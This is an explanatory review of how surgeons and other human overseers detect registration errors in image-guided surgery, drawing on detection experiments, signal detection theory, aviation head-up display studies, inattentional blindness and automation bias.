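In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023) asked 22 people to judge simulated registrations on 12 X-rays of the pelvis. They drew the errors from an estimate of which positions would plausibly fit each X-ray, so the errors resembled ones software might make. They compared three displays. The neutral one showed only the outline, the second added circles around regions that might not match, and the third added arrows from the outline to X-ray features that might fit it better.

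People did better than chance with all three displays, but not by a wide margin. Both kinds of hint beat the plain outline. When the researchers used the same cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable error for every display, the arrows gave the best accuracy, 65.1%. When they used a separate cut-off for each display, the circles did best, with 70.4%, which still means people misjudged roughly three cases in ten. Fitting the cut-off to the display tends to inflate accuracy, so 65.1% is probably the safer figure. The F1 score, which falls when people miss errors or raise false alarms, never rose above 65.7%.

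One possible explanation is that people looked in the wrong places. In *Misjudging the Machine* (2024), Cho, Taylor and Unberath tracked the eyes of people doing this task with the same three displays. All 22 participants had some background in medical imaging or image processing. The researchers divided each X-ray into squares and measured the mismatch between the real and simulated pictures in each. They gave more weight to looks at the squares with the worst mismatch.

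People who looked at the mismatched areas more often (p = 0.016) or for longer (p = 0.022) judged the size of the error better. How widely their eyes moved across the picture made no detectable difference.

The study is weak support for the idea that people would catch more errors if they looked harder. The eye tracker failed for 12 of the 22 participants, often because they shifted in their seats or wore glasses, so the result rests on ten people. The result is also a correlation, and the long looks may be an effect of seeing the error, since someone who has noticed a mismatch will naturally keep looking at it. A glaring misalignment may also both raise the weighted count of looks and be easier to judge.

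A better test of looking harder is to give people a reason to do it. In *Feeling the Stakes* (2025), Cho, Wu and colleagues did this by changing the room. They recruited 21 volunteers at a university and trained them all in an office on six X-rays of a single vertebra. Each volunteer then judged six more cases, either back in the office or in a mock operating room with a robot and a draped dummy patient. Accepting a registration in the mock operating room set the robot moving, as if to drive a needle into the vertebra, while accepting one in the office produced a message on the screen. The researchers dropped three people whose answers to a check question did not fit the room they had been in, leaving nine in each group.

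| | Office | Mock operating room |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Average clicks | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| Felt need to be careful (out of 5) | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Perceived impact of decisions (out of 5) | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.3 | 3.5 |

The robot clearly affected people in the mock operating room. They clicked about twice as often, felt that more depended on their decisions and reported a larger rise in workload. Their accuracy was nearly the same, and the differences in accuracy, sensitivity and specificity could all easily be due to chance.

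With nine people per group and six cases each, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The reported averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a loss of about 14 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of about 20. Cho and colleagues also do not say which answer counts as "positive". If sensitivity means rejecting bad registrations, the share of bad registrations caught rose from 57% to 70% in the mock operating room. If it means accepting good ones, that share fell from 83% to 77%. On either reading, participants clicked twice as much without a comparable improvement in catching bad registrations.

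Five engineers in the same group's 2025 study (Cho and colleagues) also did poorly, reaching a weighted accuracy of 54.7% when they judged pelvic registrations without help from an AI model.

### Overlays on teeth and braces

An overlay on the patient might make a misalignment easier to see, because the surgeon can compare the graphics with the anatomy. Condino, Cutolo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Registration Sanity Check for AR-guided Surgical Interventions*, for an operation in which the surgeon cuts through the upper jaw along a planned line. The surgeon wears a headset that draws the line over video of the patient. It locates the jaw by tracking three markers on a splint that fits over the teeth. If the splint sits badly, the headset draws the line in the wrong place.

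To check the alignment, the surgeon can have the headset draw something visible, such as the front teeth, the edge of the gums or the brackets of the patient's braces, and see whether the drawing lines up with the real thing. The researchers took video frames from a real operation with good alignment and shifted the graphics by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 mm along one axis, or rotated them far enough to move the edge of the tooth model by the same amounts. They classed shifts of 1 mm or more, and the matching rotations, as unacceptable. A group of 36 people, made up of 24 engineers and physicists and 12 surgeons and dentists, then each judged 114 still images, of which 72 were unacceptable and 42 acceptable.

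Sensitivity is the catch rate, and specificity is the share of acceptable images that people accepted. Median sensitivity was 79.2% with the brackets, 75% with the gum line and 60.4% with the teeth. For the largest errors, sensitivity reached 83.3% with the brackets and the gum line. Specificity was highest with the teeth, at 64.3%, compared with 57.1% for the brackets. Condino and colleagues suggest that a solid model of the teeth hides the real teeth behind it, so people see less of any mismatch and tend to accept the image.

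A specificity of 57% means that people rejected 43% of the acceptable images, a rate that would be intolerable in an operating room. The figure slightly understates their ability, though, because 36 of the 42 acceptable images contained a small error. Many of the false alarms came from people who correctly saw a misalignment but could not tell 0.5 mm from 1 mm.

How well people saw an error depended heavily on its direction. As with X-rays, they were worst at seeing shifts towards or away from the camera. Rotations were easiest to see in the plane of the picture, like a crooked painting. The hardest rotation to see was a nodding tilt, which moves the front teeth mostly in depth. Median sensitivity for that tilt was 50%, no better than chance.

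The error from a rotation also grows with distance from its centre. The 10.5-degree rotation in the study moved the edge of the tooth model by 1 mm, but it would move a point 30 mm from the centre by about 5.5 mm. Few splints can sit that crookedly without anyone noticing, but a smaller tilt can look acceptable at the teeth and still leave a much larger TRE where the saw cuts.

Experience with augmented reality had no detectable effect on sensitivity or specificity. The researchers welcome this result because it suggests that newcomers can use the method. It also suggests that practice with overlays won't do much to improve either measure.

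All of these images were still, but a surgeon can move to get another view. In *Marker-free deformable registration and fusion for augmented reality-guided positive margin localization* (2026), people who had used an overlay to find places where tumour might remain said that the graphics looked 1–2 mm off sideways and up to 1 cm off in depth. So people can notice at least large depth errors when they are free to move. But these were impressions from interviews, and they don't show how many smaller depth errors went unnoticed.

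### Whether surgeons do better by touch and experience

The obvious objection to these experiments is that their participants and tasks did not represent surgery well. Most participants were not surgeons, none could touch the anatomy, and those in the gaze study could not zoom in. A spine surgeon with a probe in the bone has far more information than a 24-year-old volunteer looking at a picture.

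The objection is weaker for systems in which someone approves a registration from a screen. Cho and colleagues (2025) expect this work to fall increasingly to technicians and other staff without traditional clinical titles, so engineers and imaging students are a reasonable stand-in for them.

Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, write that surgeons recognise subtle misalignments and compensate for them through experience and awareness of the context, whereas robots typically carry out their plans without any independent check. They cite no study for the claim about surgeons, and they also conclude that visual displays alone are not enough for reliable verification.

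The claim is plausible, especially the part about compensating. A surgeon who feels the instrument drifting towards the edge of the bone may steer back and protect the patient without concluding that the display is wrong. But this requires the surgeon's hand to be on the instrument, and the error can still affect the next step if the surgeon keeps trusting the same registration.

To test the claim directly, researchers would plant a registration error in a working navigation system, have experienced surgeons operate on a cadaver or model, and count how many noticed the error. The closest published test seems to be Santos, Ledonio and colleagues (2011), *Validity of surgeon perception of navigated pedicle screw position*. They made tracts for 418 screws in ten cadavers under navigation. After feeling the inside of each tract with a probe, the surgeon said whether the screw would stay within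 the bone or break out to one side. The researchers then dissected the spines to check. The surgeon detected 80% of the screws that broke out and correctly cleared 87% of those that did not.

That is clearly better than the results from pictures alone. In *The accuracy of intraoperative O-arm images*, three observers who didn't know the screws' true positions looked at three-dimensional scans of screws in the middle and lower spine. They detected 71% of the misplaced screws and correctly judged 76% of the rest to be well placed. A trained hand seems at least as good as a fresh scan for checking screw placement, though metal screws blur the scan around them.

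But Santos's result supports the review's claim only in part. The surgeon had used the navigation to make the tract, so the judgement relied on both the screen and touch, and nobody knows how accurate it would have been if the screen had been wrong. Probing detects holes in the wall of the bone, which a slip of the drill can cause even when the registration is perfect, and it can't detect a registration error that leaves the wall intact. The surgeon's judgement was also significantly less accurate in the neck than in the rest of the spine.

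The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people feel a breach. *Probing for thoracic pedicle screw tract violation(s)* tested four observers with different amounts of training on cadavers. The most experienced did best and the least experienced did worst, and the paper concludes that probing is probably a skill that improves with practice. With only one person at each level, the differences could also reflect individual ability. *Ball tip feeler vs. depth gauge* (Brunnemer, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared eight experienced surgeons with ten inexperienced ones on plastic spines and found no significant difference in accuracy. Training the inexperienced group to find defects did not improve their accuracy three weeks later. However, plastic may not reproduce what experts have learned to feel in real bone, and 18 people are too few to rule out a modest advantage from experience.

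Surgeons check alignment by eye in real operations. In *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies*, neurosurgeons used overlays to judge navigation accuracy against bony landmarks in 85 cases, blood vessels on the brain in 242 and the folds of the brain's surface in 40. This shows that the check is practical, but not how many errors the surgeons missed, because nobody deliberately introduced errors for them to find.

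Touch very likely helps a surgeon notice a misalignment, and experience may too, but neither comes close to guaranteeing that a surgeon will notice a shift of 2 or 3 mm. In Santos and colleagues' experiment, a surgeon who had navigation and a probe and was deliberately looking for errors still missed one in five misplaced screws.

### How much more vigilance can add

Observers can see very small misalignments under good conditions, so human eyesight is not the basic limit. In *Accuracy of 3D volumetric image registration*, eight clinical observers compared a CT scan with a shifted copy of itself, in a display where misalignment broke up an even colour. All eight detected shifts of 0.16 mm every time. The task was about as easy as it can get, because the two images were otherwise identical. In *Clinical validation of the normalized mutual information method for registration*, an observer checked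 the alignment of CT and MR brain scans using a fixed series of steps that took five to ten minutes. The check found all 24 shifts and 16 of the 17 rotations that the researchers had introduced. It also produced 28 false alarms, nearly all of about 1 mm or 1 degree. Both tasks compared two three-dimensional scans, so the observers had depth information.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, helps to explain why the display matters so much. Suppose that each registration gives the viewer an impression of how far off it looks. Bad registrations look worse on average, but the impressions vary, so the two bell curves overlap. The viewer rejects everything beyond some cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

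$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. If d′ is zero, good and bad registrations look the same. The formula gives the same answer whichever kind of registration counts as positive, so the ambiguity in the mock operating room study does not affect the result. The values below are approximate, because they come from averages or medians across people, and the tasks differ.

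| Judgement | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay of teeth | 60% | 64% | 0.6 |
| Overlay of brackets | 79% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Outline on X-ray, office | 57% | 83% | 1.1 |
| Outline on X-ray, mock operating room | 70% | 77% | 1.3 |
| Scan of a screw already in place | 71% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Navigation plus probing of the screw tract | 80% | 87% | 2.0 |

A warning to be more careful can make people more suspicious, which moves the cut-off but leaves the curves where they are. People then catch more errors only by rejecting more good registrations. With a d′ of 1, someone who wanted to catch 95% of errors would have to reject about 74% of good registrations. If one registration in 500 were bad, that would mean about 390 needless rejections for every error caught. To catch the same share of errors, they would have to reject 36% of good registrations with a d′ of 2, and about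 9% with a d′ of 3.

A warning can also make people look longer and in better places, which may raise d′. The gaze study gives some reason to think this happens. The small rise in d′ in the mock operating room fits the idea, though it could easily be chance. But looking longer can't reveal an error that the picture doesn't show. Where d′ is zero, an overseer can catch 95% of errors only by also rejecting 95% of good registrations.

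To catch errors like these, the surgeon needs different evidence. Condino and colleagues recommend checking landmarks in two perpendicular planes where possible, and relying on the feel of the splint against the teeth for the tilts that are hardest to see. With X-rays, a second picture taken from the side also helps. The 5 mm depth error moved the outline in the first picture only as much as a 0.36 mm sideways error would, but in the second picture it is a full 5 mm sideways error.

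## How a guidance display narrows attention

A second X-ray can reveal an error that the first one hides, but only if the surgeon looks at it and notices what it shows. People who are busy following guidance often don't look, or look without noticing, even when the signs of an error are in plain view. Much of the evidence for this comes from flight simulators, because pilots were steering by graphics drawn over the outside view long before surgeons used similar displays.

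### The blocked runway

A head-up display projects flight information onto glass in front of the pilot, who can read it while looking out of the windscreen. Without one, a pilot landing in poor visibility has to keep glancing between the instrument panel and the place where the runway should appear.

Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, tested eight airline pilots in a Boeing 727 simulator, with low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. The pilots flew 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. They steered more accurately with the head-up display in every condition. But when something unexpectedly blocked the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the display and 1.75 seconds without it. Two of the eight never saw the obstacle when using the display. At a landing speed of about 70 metres a second,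 an aircraft travels roughly 170 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds.

The experiment had only eight pilots, and the experimenters did not test the difference statistically. Later work supports a narrower version of the finding. *Display Compellingness* (Wickens and Yeh, 2018), a review for the US aviation regulator, describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies that compared the same kinds of information on a head-up display and on the instrument panel. Pilots did better overall with the head-up display, but they were slightly worse at noticing discrete events during landing. That difference was statistically significant only when the event was unexpected.

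The usual explanation is that people direct their attention partly by distance. The symbols appear near and the runway is far away, so a pilot concentrating on the symbols filters out the runway even though both lie in the same direction. If that is right, putting the guidance and the evidence in one line of sight doesn't ensure that anyone notices both.

### Flying through a tunnel

A pathway display, or "highway in the sky", draws the planned route in perspective as a track or tunnel for the pilot to steer along. Many versions add computer-drawn terrain. Wickens and Alexander (2009) summarised seven experiments in which pilots flew a fairly realistic simulator with the pathway on the instrument panel. Occasionally, a hazard such as a blimp or a drone appeared outside the window but not on any navigation display. Pilots typically kept to the route better with the pathway, but according to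 Wickens and Yeh, they missed 52% of these hazards with it and 28% with conventional instruments.

Pilots probably missed the hazard because they spent less time looking outside. This pathway was on the instrument panel, so it could not have covered the hazard. One of the seven experiments tracked pilots' eyes and linked the missed hazards to a larger share of time spent looking at the pathway.

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 simulator studies of unexpected events and found a similar gap. Pilots missed 55% of highly surprising events outside the window when they had a pathway display and 33% when they did not. The pool probably includes some of the same experiments, so this result is only partly independent.

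### Why pilots miss what is outside the window

The same researchers use a model of where people look. In simplified form, the attention that an area of the scene attracts is a weighted sum:

$$A = w_1(\text{salience}) - w_2(\text{effort}) + w_3(\text{expectancy}) + w_4(\text{value})$$

Salience is how much an area stands out, and effort is the work of moving the eyes to it. Expectancy is how likely something is to change there, and value is how much it matters to the task. A pathway changes constantly and is the best source of steering information, so it scores high on expectancy and value. An empty patch of sky scores low on nearly everything. A pilot who stares at the pathway is therefore scanning sensibly for steering, but this is a poor way to notice drones.

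Small changes in scanning can greatly change how often a pilot misses an event. The model's simulated pilot looks twice a second and misses an event if no look lands on it within 7.5 seconds, or 15 looks. Suppose, as a simplification, that each look has an independent 7% chance of landing on the right patch of sky. The chance of missing the event is then 0.93¹⁵, or 34%. If the pathway diverts enough looks to cut the chance per look to 4%, the miss rate rises to 54%. These percentages are illustrative, but they are close to the observed rates.

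The full model predicted all six of the miss rates it was tested on to within 14 percentage points. But the researchers chose the 7.5-second limit largely because it fitted data that included these rates, so the model's success is weaker than it seems.

Expectation had one of the largest effects in the pooled studies. Pilots missed 50% of outside events that were the first surprise of the experiment, but 23% of those that came after an earlier failure. The displays may explain some of that gap, because more of the first-surprise studies used a pathway. Knowing that navigation can be wrong gives a surgeon some protection, but a surgeon who has not seen a bad registration for years may be closer to the pilots facing their first surprise.

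The pooled figures for head-up displays are harder to interpret. After an earlier failure, pilots missed 40% of events with a head-up display and 28% without one. For first surprises, the miss rate was lower with the display (37%) than without it (48%), although that difference could be due to chance. Wickens and colleagues point out that some pilots without a head-up display were using a pathway on the panel, which would have raised their miss rate.

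A heavier workload should make pilots miss more outside events. The model predicts that pilots who have to watch a traffic display and keep their own distance from other aircraft will miss 52% of surprising outside events, rising to 83% if an engine also fails. No pilots took part in the model runs.

Clutter is a separate and simpler problem. A bright head-up image makes traffic behind it harder to see, which can affect even a pilot who is looking carefully at the right place. Wickens and Yeh attribute this to visibility rather than attention.

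Realistic graphics may also increase reliance. In Yeh and Wickens (2001), computer cues pointed out dangers in simulated terrain. Participants trusted and relied on the cues more when the terrain looked more realistic, even when the cues were not fully reliable. Beringer and Ball (2004) similarly found that pilots given sharper weather images flew on for longer into simulated bad weather, although the data could be 12 minutes old. Surgeons face the same temptation to rely too much on navigation graphics, which look equally crisp whether the registration is good or bad.

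### Surgeons and the planted screw

In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013) extended this question to surgery. They asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target point in a cadaver. They randomly assigned 17 participants to ordinary endoscope video and 15 to the same kind of video with an overlay tracing the outlines of hidden structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves.

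The researchers had arranged two surprises close to the target: a foreign body (a metal screw) and a critical complication (an optic nerve exposed in the sinus). Nobody had mentioned either, and reaching the target did not require noticing them.

The overlay made people about twice as accurate, with a median distance from the target of 2.10 mm, compared with 4.13 mm in the control group. But only one of the 15 people using the overlay noticed the screw, and none noticed the nerve. In the control group of 17, seven noticed the screw and seven noticed the nerve. One of 15 people with the overlay noticed at least one of the two, compared with 12 of 17 without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

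The number of participants who reported a finding depended heavily on how the researchers asked. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of 14 papers, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain that participants answered four questions, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had noticed a screw. Only four of the 32 reported anything in answer to the first question. The higher counts therefore include people who mentioned a finding only when prompted. Surgeons get no such prompts during an operation, so the share who would have acted on what they saw was probably lower than the headline figures.

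The review covers three more surgical experiments with overlays. In a follow-up by Dixon's group, 50 ear, nose and throat surgeons and residents did a similar task with the same two surprises. This time everyone had navigation, shown either as an overlay or on a second monitor beside the ordinary endoscope picture.

Marcus and colleagues tested 50 medical students and junior doctors who had never used an endoscope. The participants used a probe in a model head to look for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, at the base of the brain. The unexpected object was a surgical clip. Ten people had no guidance, ten had three slices of the scan on a separate screen, and thirty had one of three kinds of overlay.

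Hughes-Hallett and colleagues showed 73 surgeons and surgical residents a video of an operation with no overlay, a wireframe overlay or a solid overlay. The viewers had not been told that a swab would appear near the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle.

| Experiment | Surprise | No guidance | Separate screen | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | Screw | 7 of 17 | – | 1 of 15 |
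| Dixon and colleagues | Exposed nerve | 7 of 17 | – | 0 of 15 |
| Dixon's follow-up | Screw | – | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Dixon's follow-up | Exposed nerve | – | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Marcus | Clip | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Swab at the edge | 7 of 24 | – | 12 of 49 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Suture in the middle | 22 of 24 | – | 44 of 49 |

In the last experiment, unlike the earlier ones, the overlay made almost no difference, but how busy the viewers were did matter. The researchers told about half of them to count the movements of two instruments and let the rest just watch. Of the 39 who were counting, 3 noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched. The suture was so central that about nine in ten people saw it either way.

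Hughes-Hallett and colleagues think mental load explains the earlier results too. Dixon's participants had to keep a tracked probe and its reference marker in the camera's line of sight while using the guidance, and that extra work may have made them miss the screw. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in that the people watching the video didn't have to steer by the overlay, so they could ignore it. A pathway display presumably absorbs pilots because they need it to fly, so testing an overlay that participants don't need is a poor way to find out whether overlays absorb surgeons.

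### How much of the blame belongs to the overlay

The clip experiment suggests that having guidance narrows attention more than drawing it over the scene does. Only 4 of 10 people noticed the clip when the guidance was on a separate screen, compared with 10 of 30 with an overlay and 9 of 10 with no guidance. Dixon's original experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Its control group had no guidance, so the overlay group differed both in what they knew and in where they saw it.

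People also miss things without any guidance. Ten of the 17 surgeons in Dixon's control group missed the screw. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it. In a similar search for nodules, 33 of 50 radiologists failed to report a large breast mass.

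Having a task narrows attention, and guidance probably narrows it further by making the task more absorbing. The gorilla is also evidence against the scanning model's assumption that an event is noticed once the simulated eye lands on it. In the Johns Hopkins gaze study, people who looked longer at mismatched areas judged X-ray alignment better, but people can still look at an error without noticing it.

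Hults and colleagues doubt that these surgical experiments measured inattentional blindness in the strict sense, which requires the object to be entirely unexpected. Someone who spots the screw may start looking for other oddities, so the nerve is no longer entirely unexpected. This can't have happened much in Dixon's control group. Seven people noticed the screw, seven noticed the nerve and 12 noticed at least one, so only two noticed both. If the two were independent, about three would have noticed both.

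According to the review, what psychologists call the miss makes no difference to the patient. But it may matter to a hospital deciding what to do about it. People with better attention and memory scores tend to do better when they deliberately divide their attention between tasks, but a meta-analysis of 74 samples found little relation between such scores and noticing something truly unexpected. A hospital could perhaps choose overseers who are good at watching for known faults, but it probably can't choose ones who are good at noticing the unexpected.

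The displays also do a great deal of good, which has to be weighed against the hazards they cause surgeons to miss. Suppose, for illustration, that one operation in 200 contains a hazard like the exposed nerve or the screw. In Dixon's experiment, the overlay raised the share of people who missed both surprises by 64 percentage points. At that rate, it would cause an extra missed hazard in about one operation in 310. It would also put the instrument about 2 mm closer to the target in every operation. If the added accuracy prevented an equally serious injury more often than once in 310 operations, the overlay would be worth having.

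Wickens and Yeh similarly conclude that the advantages of head-up displays far outweigh the drawbacks, which they would address through training rather than design changes. Their conclusion depends on dangerous surprises being rare and on pilots having other ways to learn of them. Most air traffic, for instance, appears on a traffic display as well as outside the window. A surgeon may have no second way to learn that a nerve is in an unexpected place.

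### When the guidance itself is wrong

All four surgical experiments tested whether surgeons noticed planted objects, such as a screw, so they don't show how often surgeons using an overlay would catch a bad registration. The guidance around a planted object can be perfectly correct. Noticing that the crosshair is 5 mm off is a different task, because the surgeon has to compare the guidance with the anatomy.

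Surgeons might notice a misalignment more often than a stray screw. Checking the alignment is part of the overseer's job, so a mismatch is less surprising, and the surgeon is already looking at the crosshair. But checking also requires attention to the anatomy, and the surgeons who missed the screw were evidently paying very little attention to parts of it. A small misalignment is also much harder to see than a screw.

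Aviation has a little direct evidence. Besides blocking the runway, Fischer and colleagues secretly shifted the guidance. On some approaches they moved the head-up symbols up, down or sideways relative to the real scene, and on others they put a sideways bend in the simulated radio beam that guides aircraft to the runway. None of these faults made the pilots' sideways steering worse, but all of them changed how the pilots controlled their height. Good steering doesn't prove that the pilots recognised the fault, because they may have steered by the real runway once it came into view.

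*Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display* reports where eight 727 pilots looked during what seem to be the same simulator sessions. When the guidance beam was offset sideways, the number and length of their glances up and down hardly changed. They may still have suspected a fault. The instrument panel probably relied on the same offset beam, in which case looking down would not have helped, and a pilot who had noticed the fault would have done better to keep looking at the runway.

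A later experiment by Fadden, Ververs and Wickens (2001) measured detection more directly. Pilots flew a final approach in which the guidance did not line up with the runway. Those using a pathway on the head-up display took about four seconds longer to notice the misalignment than those using conventional head-up symbols, but the difference was only marginally significant. Wickens and Yeh report that the same pathway seemed to help pilots notice a blocked runway exit after landing, although too few such events occurred to be sure.

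In another experiment with faulty guidance, Yeh and colleagues (2018) gave airline crews an electronic map for taxiing in poor visibility. When the map included a moving symbol for the aircraft's own position, captains spent substantially more time looking at the map and less time looking outside. Yet they responded no worse when the symbol unexpectedly failed.

These results fit together if a display helps people notice faults that are visible on it but hinders them from noticing faults that are visible only in the world. Fadden and colleagues found this pattern with head-up displays, which improved detection of events on the display but not of unexpected events outside. A frozen or missing symbol is visible on the display. A bad registration usually isn't, so the only sign of it is in the tissue. If the pattern carries over to surgery, an absorbing display makes bad registrations harder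 to catch. This is a reasonable expectation but not an established fact, because it rests on a handful of simulator experiments with small numbers of pilots.

### Changing the display

Designers have tried several ways to give people guidance without drawing their attention away from everything else, but the measured effects are mostly small or uncertain.

In Dixon's follow-up, 60% of people noticed the screw when the guidance was on a second monitor, compared with 32% when it was an overlay. People were equally accurate with both. With 25 people in each group, the difference in noticing the screw could be chance (p ≈ 0.09, exact test), and nobody in the monitor group noticed the exposed nerve. The clip experiment found almost no advantage for a separate screen.

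By contrast, Avrumova and Lebl (2023), in *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery*, argue that projecting guidance onto the operative field as an overlay would remove the errors that arise when surgeons have to keep shifting attention from the patient to a remote screen. They cite an experiment by Léger and colleagues in which people doing a simple surgical planning task with conventional guidance divided their attention about equally between the patient and the monitor. With an overlay, they kept their attention on the guidance images 90–95% of the time.

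Those figures do not settle the argument. An overlay's guidance images include the view of the patient, so someone watching them has the anatomy in sight nearly all the time. But the pilots who never noticed the obstacle they were landing towards also had the outside scene in view. The surgical experiments suggest that surgeons using an overlay can still miss what is in front of them, and that the overlay may make this more likely.

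A separate screen also requires the surgeon to carry a position from one picture to the other by memory, a drawback that an experiment with a screw can't reveal. When an overlay traces the edge of a bone, the surgeon can see any gap between the drawn edge and the real one. Moving the guidance off the patient might therefore help surgeons notice stray objects but make misalignment harder to notice.

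**Showing the overlay only on request.** One overlay in the clip experiment was partly transparent and appeared only when the user asked for it. Four of its ten users noticed the clip, the same as with the always-on wire mesh and the separate screen. With ten people in a group, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large benefit. A surgeon might also ask for the overlay when the anatomy is most confusing and most needs a second look.

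Two of the ten people using a solid overlay noticed the clip, compared with four of the ten using a wire mesh. In the video experiment, 5 of 25 noticed the swab with a solid overlay and 7 of 24 with a wireframe. A larger share noticed the object with the lighter drawing in both comparisons, but the differences are far too small to rule out chance.

The evidence for an effect of brightness is better. In *Monocular Presentation Attenuates Change Blindness During the Use of Augmented Reality* (Kitamura, Kinosada and Shinohara, 2019), 36 students looked at two versions of a picture that alternated every second and tried to find the difference. A translucent grey rectangle covered the whole picture for the first quarter of a second after each switch. Students who saw the rectangle with both eyes needed an average of 4.18 switches to find the difference when the rectangle was bright and 3.05 when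 it was dim. Even the dim rectangle slowed them down compared with no rectangle.

In the same experiment, a group of 12 students saw the rectangle with the right eye only. However bright the rectangle was, they found the differences about as quickly as a group who saw no rectangle. The researchers attribute this to the brain's tendency to suppress the duller image, here the blank rectangle, when the two eyes receive very different ones.

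This is the clearest measured benefit of any of these designs, but the task was very different from surgery. The students were looking for a change and had no reason to look at the rectangle. A surgeon needs to read the overlay, so an image that the brain suppresses would be useless as guidance. If the overlay had enough colour and detail to hold the surgeon's attention, the brain might suppress the view of the patient instead. Kitamura and colleagues raise this possibility and add that competition between the eyes could be tiring.

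In some head-up displays, the symbols line up with the real runway and move with it as the aircraft turns. Head-up displays can make unexpected events harder to notice, and according to Wickens and Yeh, attaching the symbols to the scene reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The improvement is probably because pilots can attend to the symbols and the runway as one thing. Surgical overlays already work this way, and Dixon's surgeons still missed the nerve. Attached graphics also need accurate alignment, which is what the overseer is supposed to be checking.

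Causse and colleagues (2013) found that dimming the main flight display very briefly helped pilots break off from it and notice a warning elsewhere in the cockpit. The method suits a system that has detected a problem and can time the dimming to match. A surgical navigation system with a bad registration doesn't detect the error, so it could only dim the picture at intervals or at chosen moments, such as just before drilling. The method would then depend on the surgeon using the pause to look at the anatomy.

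In the video experiment, the viewers' workload affected whether they noticed the swab far more than the kind of overlay did. Of those who were free to watch, 47% noticed it, compared with 8% of those who were counting instrument movements. The surgeon has to operate and can't only watch, but an assistant could take over some of the secondary work, such as keeping the markers in the camera's view, and a team member who isn't steering the instrument could watch the anatomy while the surgeon follows the crosshair.

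## Experts who follow a machine against evidence in view

A surgeon may notice a bony ridge 5 mm from where the screen shows it and still drill at the crosshair. Researchers can make the machine wrong on purpose to test whether people miss the conflicting evidence or see it and follow the machine anyway, but nearly all the people tested this way have been pilots, image readers or students.

### What nobody has tried on surgeons

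No published experiment seems to have given practising surgeons deliberately wrong navigation while they could see or touch the anatomy. Dixon's overlay was correct, and Santos's surgeon was checking screw tracts made with working navigation. Sonographers also move an instrument while watching a screen, and according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no experiment has exposed them to deliberately incorrect AI suggestions during live scanning.

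The closest surgical work comes from psychologists in Berlin and surgeons in Leipzig. In a conference paper also called *Automation in Surgery*, Luz, Mueller and colleagues (2010) tested a system that tracks the drill and stops it at the edge of a safe zone marked on the scan. Fourteen advanced medical students and new doctors each performed a simulated mastoidectomy twice, once with the system and once without. In this operation, the surgeon mills away infected bone behind the ear while avoiding the facial nerve and the sigmoid sinus, a large vein that drains the brain. Sensors in the artificial skull recorded any damage.

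Three of the 14 participants cut into the vein when working unaided, and none did with the system. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.25, exact test). The operation took 100 minutes with the system and 64 without it, and participants found the system frustrating. It often stopped the drill for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the camera losing track of the markers. Participants would have had to look up from the microscope and study the navigation display to find out why.

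The researchers did not introduce a registration error. If they had shifted the registration by 5 mm, the safe zone would have moved too, and the drill could have kept turning in the wall of the vein. Luz, Mueller and colleagues warn that surgeons who trust such a system too much might neglect their own monitoring, but their experiment didn't test this.

Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017) later reviewed how image-guided surgery affects surgeons' performance and distinguished systems that only supply information from those that intervene in the surgeon's decisions and actions. The distinction matters when the registration is wrong. A misplaced crosshair harms the patient only if the surgeon acts on it, but a misplaced safe zone can do harm if the surgeon keeps milling until the drill stops.

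Nobody knows what share of surgeons would follow a crosshair against a landmark they can see, whether the feel of the bone would change their minds, or whether senior surgeons would do better than trainees. In the German survey, only 7% of surgeons said they would follow the system over their own assessment. But professional pilots have given similarly reassuring answers about their instruments, and researchers have compared those answers with how the pilots behaved.

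### The engine that was not on fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits on simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. In the most striking failure, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the cockpit's central alerting display showed a false engine fire warning during a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. While preparing for the flight, the pilots had been reminded of five other indicators of an engine fire, none of which supported the warning.

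Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

The evidence against the message was an absence of expected signs, which is easier to overlook than a gauge showing a dangerous reading, but it was strong. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five other indicators responds to a real fire nine times out of ten, independently of the rest. All five would then stay quiet in only one fire in 100,000. On the questionnaire, the pilots themselves rejected what would otherwise be a fair defence, that an airliner flies safely with one engine off and so a needless shutdown is a minor mistake compared with ignoring a real fire.

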